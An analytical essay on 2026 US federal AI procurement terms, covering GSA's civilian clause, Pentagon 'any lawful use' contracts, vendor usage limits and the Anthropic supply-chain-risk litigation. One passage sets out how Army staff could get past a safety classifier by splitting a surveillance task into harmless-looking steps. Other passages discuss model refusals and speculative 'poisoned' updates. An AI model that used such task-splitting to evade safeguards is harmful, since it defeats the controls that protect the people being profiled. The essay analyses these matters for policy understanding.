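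There is a serious argument for a licence covering every lawful purpose. Legislatures and courts decide what agencies may do, and a private supplier isn't accountable to them in the same way. An agency that builds a benefits service on a model also needs to know that the service won't stop working when the lab revises its policy. The counterargument is that a supplier may understand its product's failures better than the buyer does, and a model can be unreliable for a lawful use. Such a licence removes the lab's ability to object on engineering grounds as well as ethical ones.

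The March draft did allow the agency and contractor, if both agreed, to revise the paragraph containing the licence and the ban on refusals when negotiating a particular order. A large lab selling directly might have restored some of its limits this way, but a small reseller would have had less chance, particularly if the lab's terms were not negotiable either.

In June, GSA limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence (PSC, 2026). An agency might buy a model to summarise benefit claims and later want to use it to search claimants' social media posts. The March licence would have allowed this if the search was lawful, whatever the lab's policy. Under the June licence, the agency would have to change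 the order first, which would give the contractor a chance to object.

A narrower licence doesn't guarantee that a lab's limits on use will apply. If the original order includes searching social media, that use is within the contract's purpose. According to Wiley, GSA clarified in the final text that the clause takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. A vendor that opposes a use should therefore object while the parties are writing the scope of work, since signing and then relying on a policy posted on a website would be risky.

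Under GSA's existing clause *552.212-4*, a vendor term that would make the government pay certain unapproved fees or damages is unenforceable, even if an official clicks "I agree". But GSA schedules usually include vendors' standard licences. The March draft did not mention those licences, an omission that Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) described as almost as noteworthy as the draft's new requirements. Leaving them out would have removed the usual way for a lab's usage policy to become part of a government sale.

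### What remains of the "unbiased AI principles"

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), two digital rights groups, objected to the principles in a joint letter with EPIC and Upturn. Companies also complained that the term was vague. The final clause drops the list of principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". A contractor must instead use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

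Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Tillipman considered the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but noted that GSA could not ignore the president's order. The groups did not get everything they wanted, because agencies can still request documents and testing methods tied to the principles and run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses.

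Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could label content ideological simply because they disliked it. Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at CDT, told Will that an official might still try to coerce a vendor, though the shorter text left less opportunity for political use. That seems right about the contractor's duties, but the agency's power to suspend a system appears to have widened. The drafts let the agency suspend a system until the contractor resolved performance issues, while the final text lets it suspend use "at any time". An official who dislikes a model's answers may therefore have little need to prove that the model broke a principle.

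The same powers could help an agency enforce a safety norm. Labs test a model before release, but an agency's version may have different instructions, data sources and filters. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, an article on a technology blog (Zava, 2026), the final clause lets the government test the system as its own users receive it and requires the contractor to make best efforts to supply the tools. If the lab's system card reports that the model refuses certain harmful requests, for example, an agency could check whether the purchased product refuses them too. If it doesn't, the agency can suspend use while the contractor investigates.

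### Passing duties to suppliers

Flow-down is difficult because the company with the government contract may control very little of the model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The March draft would have made the company responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with every provision, even though its agreement with that supplier was a click-through it could not negotiate. A small company in that position would owe the government compliance that it has no right to demand from the lab.

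In June, GSA proposed to solve this with a separate companion clause for each of the four supplier roles. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this would have reached developers and hosts with no direct contract with the government. The plan would have given labs express duties, but it worked badly for models that anyone can download, because a developer that publishes model weights may never learn that a contractor is using them, let alone sign a clause.

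Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes open models, argued that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir, which runs a platform on which agencies use models from several developers, called it irrational to hold such a company responsible for every aspect of a third party's system. It also argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule, and asked the agency to withdraw the proposal (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

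Nvidia got most of what it wanted. The final flow-down covers subcontractors only if they handle government data, so a developer that only publishes weights should fall outside it. Contractors also don't have to pass on the rules about foreign ownership and control for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exemption doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

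Palantir got much less. GSA kept the rule and left the main contractor responsible for implementing it. The contractor must use best efforts to investigate and oversee its subcontractors, and must show compliance through flow-down terms, subcontractors' statements and records of its checks. These duties at least give a platform company a recognised way to show that it acted properly, but no control over another firm's model.

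The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, made a similar complaint about disclosure. It told GSA that contractors could not generally guarantee a model's neutrality or provide as much detail about intermediate steps as the draft required. The final clause requires a contractor to supply a summary of an AI agent's recorded actions, the sources it retrieved and the choice of model for each task, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. GSA acknowledges in the clause, as quoted by Zava, that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary can show an agency that the system searched a particular database, but it can't prove why the model reached its answer.

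It is hard to tell how much any one comment influenced the changes. GSA (2026) told vendors in March that it would consider their comments but not formally respond, and it did not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of the final text. GSA had narrowed the licence by 17 June, so the comments that Palantir and Nvidia filed that summer cannot explain that change. PSC had commented on the first draft in March, so it could have influenced the change.

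### Abuse monitoring and government data

The clause makes it harder for labs to monitor government customers for abuse, because a person sometimes has to read a flagged conversation. The March draft required "eyes off" handling of government data. Staff at the contractor or lab could read the data only if strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and had to record each access in a log the government could see. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that contractors cannot stop commercial providers from reviewing content.

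The government has good reason to restrict labs' access to the requests officials send to a model, because those requests may reveal an investigation, a negotiating position or a planned purchase. But a lab that cannot examine an agency's requests will struggle to tell whether the agency is breaking the lab's usage policy, and may lose much of its ability to enforce that policy.

Usage records can also be sensitive when no single record contains a secret. At GSA's listening session in July, Tillipman proposed deciding what to protect by asking whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer how the government operates even if no single record shows it. According to Will, GSA's final definition of "government usage context" uses nearly the same questions. No other individual's proposal matches the finished clause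 as clearly.

Suppose a lab's logs show that an agency has begun sending hundreds of questions a night about shipping through one port. Each entry might contain only a time and a topic label, but together the entries could reveal that the agency is conducting an inquiry. The new definition is broad enough to cover this pattern.

Under the final text, companies that provide hosting, support, security, maintenance and similar services may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A lab could plausibly argue that detecting a cyberattack is part of security. It would have a weaker case for reading conversations to check whether an agency is using the model for surveillance that the lab's policy forbids. A lab that considers such checks essential should ask for them in the order, perhaps with software that flags conversations for an agency official to review.

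The contractor must also delete government data when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The deletion must include backups, search indexes and the weights of any model customised for the agency. Deletion protects the agency, but it may remove material an outside investigator would need to find out how officials used the model.

### When an update weakens a safeguard

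Labs update their models often, so a system card can become outdated during a contract. The clause gives every agency that uses it some protection. If a contractor identifies a material change that weakens guardrails, makes outputs more biased, or degrades truthfulness or performance, it must notify the government within seven calendar days. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, the evaluation method and any harm found.

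Suppose an agency orders a $4 million assistant from an integrator. On 1 March, the lab behind the model changes a filter, and the assistant starts giving dangerous chemical instructions that it used to refuse. The integrator finds the problem in routine tests on 10 March and has until 17 March to notify the agency, 16 days after the filter changed.

A separate 72-hour deadline applies to reporting material violations of the clause. If the weaker filter also materially breaches one of the integrator's duties under the clause, the integrator may have to report it by 13 March, before the seven days are up. If the only violation is missing the 17 March deadline, and that failure is material, the integrator has until the end of 20 March to report it. A careful integrator would avoid a dispute over the deadlines by reporting the problem as soon as it found it.

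The agency can suspend the assistant as soon as it learns of the problem, without waiting for either deadline. Meanwhile, the integrator can ask the lab to restore the filter or add its own. If either fix works, the agency may not need to terminate the order.

If the agency terminates for cause and the integrator is liable for decommissioning costs, that liability is capped at 25% of the affected order, which is $1 million in this example. If the costs were $600,000, the integrator would pay all of them. If they were $1.6 million, it would pay $1 million and the agency would absorb the other $600,000. The cap is based only on the affected order, so it would still be $1 million if the integrator held $20 million in total orders.

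The March draft had no cap, but it imposed decommissioning liability only for failing to comply with the president's unbiased AI principles. That left out the misuse risks that are central to labs' safety frameworks. A contractor whose model gave truthful and politically neutral instructions for making a poison would have owed nothing under that provision, though the agency could still have suspended the system and ordinary contract remedies might have applied.

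An integrator that pays the government can recover the money from the lab only if its supply agreement with the lab allows it. A sensible agreement would also require the lab to give notice before it weakens a safeguard and to keep the old version available for a while. Otherwise, the integrator has to discover the lab's changes through its own tests.

The GSA clause gives agencies some help when a vendor replaces a model. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. When a third party controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava cites a Claude model that Anthropic scheduled for retirement on 30 November 2026, with 61 days'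 notice. An integrator that used all five business days would still have left its customer several weeks to test a replacement.

An unannounced change to an existing model is harder to catch, because the seven-day reporting period starts only when the contractor identifies the change. A contractor that seldom tests its product may therefore have little to report. The Energy Department's clause is stronger on this point because it requires notice before such a change. Agencies using GSA's clause can reduce the risk by running the same refusal tests every week on the system their staff use, but they will need people who can write the tests and interpret the results.

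## Setting limits on use in a military contract

The Pentagon had already settled on a broader rule while GSA was still drafting its civilian clause. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It gives the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. It also orders the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

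The "any lawful use" language changes what a contract permits. The order about usage policies may also apply to the model itself, since Tillipman reads the order as covering technical guardrails, including refusals. Without that order, an officer could have a contractual right to make a lawful request and the model could still refuse it.

Hegseth justified the strategy by the need for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a model behaves as intended. Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the standard term changes the bargaining because the government now has to justify adding oversight.

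### How far the Pentagon has carried out the memo

The Pentagon has made more visible progress with its vendors than with its contract rules. In February the legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2026) noted that the "any lawful use" language was not yet public, and the department does not appear to have published a standard clause since. On 20 October it issued contract templates for AI purchases that carry out the president's "unbiased AI principles", but Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, mentions no "any lawful use" clause in them.

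By 1 May, eight companies had already agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

In June the president went further than Hegseth had. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system that personnel depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even if they are only subcontractors. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. According to Breaking Defense, a waiver could let the National Security Agency (NSA) keep using Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

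### Three ways to write a limit

A vendor that wants to limit military use can name the forbidden uses in the contract, tie the limits to existing law and policy, or keep running technical controls that block those uses. Anthropic insisted on naming the forbidden uses, while OpenAI combined references to law with technical controls.

| | Named ban | Reference to law and policy | Safety stack |
|---|---|---|---|
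| Who interprets the limit | Both parties read the contract's own words; Anthropic wanted the power to enforce its reading | The Pentagon, at least when the use happens | The vendor, when it trains the model and sets its classifiers |
| Who can stop a use in progress | Pentagon officials; the vendor only if it can see the use and cut off access | Pentagon officials | The vendor's software or staff |
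| What remedy follows | The vendor objects, or ends the contract if its terms allow | The same, usually after a dispute about what the law means | The request fails, and the Pentagon has to complain, rephrase it or use another model |

### Anthropic's named bans

In February, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's two bans in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). They cover mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He wrote that Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never included either use. A named ban applies even when the use is legal, and "any lawful use" language is meant to prevent that.

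The Pentagon offered new wording, but Anthropic said it "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use, Fortune (2026) reported in February. Without the wording, it is hard to tell how close the two sides came to an agreement.

A ban on a named use is easy to understand, but its scope can still be disputed. Amodei did not say how many people a surveillance programme must cover to count as "mass". His definition of "fully autonomous" would also exclude a weapon whose operator approves each target after a one-second glance.

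The bigger weakness is that a ban doesn't let the vendor see what the customer is doing. An airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 schoolchildren. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he did not know. A company that can't tell whether its model was used in a widely reported strike will have trouble enforcing a ban on secret surveillance.

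Anthropic did not ask to approve missions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. Someone must still decide whether a particular mission falls within a forbidden area. According to Tillipman, Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce the limits, which would have let it challenge the Pentagon's decision.

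A federal judge later overturned the supply chain risk designation that followed Anthropic's refusal. The D.C. Circuit, however, backed the company's removal under a separate supply chain statute, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

### OpenAI's references to law

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's designation. The next day, it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The excerpt permits use "for all lawful purposes" and then sets limits, nearly all of which depend on some other rule.

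The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit does not apply where none of these requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it can influence how much the limit covers.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes won't loosen it. The published text clearly supports this only for Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which it cites by its date of 25 January 2023. It also refers to "Department policy" without giving a date. In June, NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. If a new version required human control in fewer cases, OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about which version applied, and OpenAI has not published a clause that would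 settle the disagreement.

The same sentence covers "other high-stakes decisions", but again only those for which existing authorities require a human's approval. OpenAI's public red line is wider and rules out all high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit systems. A high-stakes decision that the law lets a machine make would cross that red line without breaking the published contract terms.

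Some of this wording brings military norms to the lab. The contract for OpenAI's models repeats the Pentagon directive's existing requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous testing in realistic environments before deployment.

The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The words "unconstrained" and "private" narrow the ban, because the Pentagon could argue that monitoring under a written internal procedure is not unconstrained, or that records anyone can buy are not private.

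### Pressure from staff and users

The deal drew objections inside and outside OpenAI. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store, according to Tillipman. Sam Altman admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March he posted an internal memo on X announcing new surveillance terms.

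OpenAI said publicly that it amended the contract to make its principles as clear as possible, and that the Pentagon shared them. Tillipman attributes the amendment to the backlash. The timing and Altman's admission support Tillipman's account, but the letter and the boycott came so close together that nobody can tell which mattered more. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the parties had not formally signed the revised agreement as of 3 March, so OpenAI published the new terms before they were final.

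The first new sentence provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The opening phrase could reinforce the ban, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. Tillipman favours the second reading, because the rest of the agreement also relies on legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

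The word "intentionally" creates another gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign company's contacts, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 300 Americans. The Pentagon could say it did not intend to watch them. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or sets a procedure for handling information produced this way.

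According to a further sentence, the department understands the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is the amendment's most valuable part because it covers bought data, which the February text did not mention, and would make it harder for the Pentagon to claim later that it had understood the ban differently. But "deliberate" raises much the same problem as "intentionally".

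The amendment is broader than either company's red line in one respect. It refers to domestic surveillance without the word "mass", so on its face it protects even a single person. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but that assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted.

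If the Pentagon broke these terms, OpenAI says it could terminate "as with any contract". If the deal is an Other Transaction agreement, as Tillipman infers from press reports, OpenAI could do so only if it had negotiated that right. Termination would also withdraw the whole service.

### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI argues that its technical controls protect its red lines better than a usage policy could. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers, and staff with security clearances are "in the loop". OpenAI says these controls let it check independently whether anyone crosses a red line.

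OpenAI also says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which a cloud-only deal doesn't permit. This argument is reasonable when applied to a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in a data centre could send it instructions.

The contract and the safety stack may also conflict. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use, and the published terms contain no answer. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its controls. Altman sounded less certain when he told staff, in remarks Tillipman quotes, that he hoped good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". A vendor in that position can keep its controls as long as the customer wants the model enough to accept them.

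NSPM-11 weakens that position further. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the memorandum's ban on disabling systems settles the question of who controls a deployed system, and does so on the government's terms. A classifier that blocks a lawful request arguably lets a company "prevent use" of the system, and a classifier update could count as a material change that needs the government's approval. OpenAI could answer that the Pentagon knew about the safety stack and approved it by signing. That would be a good defence of the controls in place in February, but a weaker defence of any restriction added later.

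Contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit suggest that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. One document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says that this document was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but later withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active OpenAI contract.

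In both accounts, someone at the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but they differ on whether OpenAI agreed. The contract version dated 27 February has a section under the same heading and another called "System Oversight", but the government redacted the text of both. Outsiders therefore can't check OpenAI's account of its controls against the contract.

### Google and the other vendors

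Google reached its agreement with the Pentagon in late April 2026 by amending an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). The known wording comes from a report by The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter rather than a published contract. According to that report, the Pentagon can use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".

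*Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the most detailed account of the limits. Under the reported wording, the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for a binding duty. The oversight phrase may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the Pentagon could use the system for domestic mass surveillance if a suitable official supervised it.

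Google also gave up the means of enforcing the limit. Tom's Hardware reported that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and has no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If the reported wording is accurate, Turner is right that Google could do little to enforce that view.

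Employee pressure achieved less at Google than it had in 2018. More than 560 employees published a letter urging Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal, and news of the agreement broke hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google then told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) pointed out in May that Google could now argue that its rivals had accepted similar terms and that refusing could bring serious legal and business risks. In 2018 Google had no example of what might happen to a company that refused.

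In February, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. A company can decline a project without asking the customer to accept a limit, so a norm of internal review survives more easily under "any lawful use" terms.

Much less is known about the other vendors. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but gives no contract terms. Fortune reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's. The Google and xAI documents released to The Intercept contain no "System Oversight" section, but the government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks, which could include one.

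The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are better documented, despite heavy redactions. They required the labs to brief the Pentagon on their models, comment on its AI strategy, join tabletop exercises and forecast risks from upcoming models. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. In return, the labs could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and data for testing models on military tasks. These terms let the labs pass safety practices to the Pentagon but don't limit any use. They also give the Pentagon a regular way to influence what the labs build.

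Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that labs have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and wanted independent assessments instead. A lab's forecast can still be useful because the lab knows what it plans to release, but the Pentagon would need a way to check it.

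### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument, like the case for GSA's March licence, is based on democratic authority, because voters choose the people who control the armed forces but not a lab's chief executive. In NSPM-11, the president said that public trust in the military depends on an unbroken chain of command from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as arguing that the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company".

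This argument is also practical, because a commander who plans an operation around a model needs it to work when the operation begins. If the vendor can withdraw it over a legal disagreement, a decision made in San Francisco may endanger soldiers. A unit that uses models from four companies could face four sets of rules. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies should not make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

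Toh and Mullins accept that dependence on vendors is a problem, but their solution is for the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially its data systems. Demanding better terms from a supplier doesn't help much if the military can't do without that supplier. They wrote that it was still unclear in October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

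Anthropic's best argument is about safety. Amodei wrote that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangers troops and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons forever, and he offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. He says the department did not accept.

This argument supports the weapons ban much better than the surveillance ban. Amodei argued that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. He may be right, but here the company is disagreeing with the law, not reporting a defect in its product as it did with weapons. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should fix the law. Tillipman also thinks these questions belong with Congress and the courts, but concludes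 that "any lawful use" contracts are no substitute for their decisions either.

The strength of both arguments depends on the contract's terms. The government's fear of losing a tool during an operation is a good reason to reject a vendor's right to switch off the model at will. It is a weaker reason to reject a ban on specific uses that both sides agree to before signing, because the military can plan around the ban and buy another product for the forbidden task. The safety argument justifies a vendor's refusal to sell its model for a use it considers dangerous, but it does not justify letting the vendor review each mission.

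### One request under each design

Suppose an Army office buys phone-location and web-browsing records for 50,000 people who live near a base in the United States. Its staff ask a model to link the records, profile each person's movements and contacts, and list everyone who attended protests at the gate. Amodei says current law lets the government buy such detailed records without a warrant. Suppose the Army's lawyers conclude that both the purchase and the analysis are legal.

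If the contract banned mass domestic surveillance by name, the Army's legal advice would not matter. The Army could argue that 50,000 people are too few to count as "mass", or that this is base security and not surveillance, but neither argument looks strong. However, unless the model refused or the vendor could monitor its use on the Army's network, the vendor might first learn of the list from a newspaper. It could then object or try to end the contract, but the Army would already have the names.

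OpenAI's February wording would probably have let the request through if the Army argued that commercially available records are not private. The March wording points the other way, because the amendment refers to both deliberate tracking and commercially acquired data, and the staff are using such data to track people deliberately. To get around it, the Army could rely on "consistent with applicable laws" and argue that lawful surveillance is outside the ban, or recast the job as a search for foreign agents that happens to produce profiles of local residents. Some of those residents may have no protection, because "U.S. persons" in surveillance law generally means citizens and permanent residents, not everyone who lives in the country. In each case the Army's lawyers would decide first, and OpenAI could dispute their answer only if it learned of the request.

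A classifier in the safety stack might recognise a table of home addresses, location histories and protest dates, and block the request within seconds. But the staff could split the job into steps that each look like ordinary data work. They might ask the model to clean a spreadsheet, then match device numbers across two files, then rank the devices by how often they appeared at certain coordinates. The classifier would have to follow the whole sequence to detect the purpose. If it were set too strictly, it could also block a harmless study of traffic around the base.

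Under Google's reported terms, the Army could assign an officer to review the list and argue that the review was appropriate human oversight. If a filter still blocked the request, the government could ask Google to adjust the filter.

Better drafting could close some of these gaps. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or requiring a set procedure when those by-products occur. For example, the contract could require the system to log any output that profiles identifiable people in the United States, and to hold it until a lawyer outside the unit has reviewed it. The contract could also state which provision prevails when the safety stack blocks a lawful request, and let the vendor suspend one kind of use without interrupting the rest of the service.

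## What happens when the military refuses the limits

Better contract drafting can't help a vendor whose customer rejects any limit beyond the law. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits. The US government responded by banning Anthropic's products, designating the company a supply chain risk and ordering military contractors to stop dealing with it. Two federal courts have since ruled differently on those measures.

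### From talks to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's final ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), contains the fullest account of the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The talks began in autumn 2025 and concerned a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

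The Pentagon had worked under both bans for two years. In that time it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and recorded no supply chain concern about the company. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the two uses the bans forbade. If his statement was true, the dispute was mainly about who had the power to decide on such uses.

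Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, publicly refused on 26 February.

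### Three orders in five days

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the same post he forbade every company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes.

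Civilian agencies quickly began cutting ties with Anthropic. GSA suspended the company's models on its USAi service, a State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. But contract talks continued. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Emil Michael wrote to Anthropic about its latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

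### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply chain security and applies to federal agencies more widely. Before excluding a supplier under either statute, an official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

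Section 4713 defines supply chain risk more broadly than Section 3252. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Section 4713 refers to "any person" and adds to a similar list the risk that they may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. A company that openly builds restrictions into its model is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but easier to describe as a person manipulating how a product works.

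The two kinds of case also go to different courts. A supplier can challenge a section 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and must file within 60 days. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in Lin's court in San Francisco, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Lin suspended all three on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The ruling left Anthropic with a court order protecting its other business but still shut out of Pentagon work.

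### The retaliation case

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Much of her evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in the four-page memo behind the designation that the risk grew partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated the memo 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation.

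Lin also found the security reasons unconvincing. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change the model's behaviour, it would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. The government did not rebut this, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and that many defence software suppliers could sabotage an update.

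The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

Lin also found serious procedural faults. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering and was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the milder measures he had considered, which the statute requires him to discuss. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them, and she held that this violated its right to due process.

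Anthropic lost one significant claim. Lin found that it had not shown that the president exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory.

### The security case

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He began with Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude to prevent behavior the company doesn't want. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

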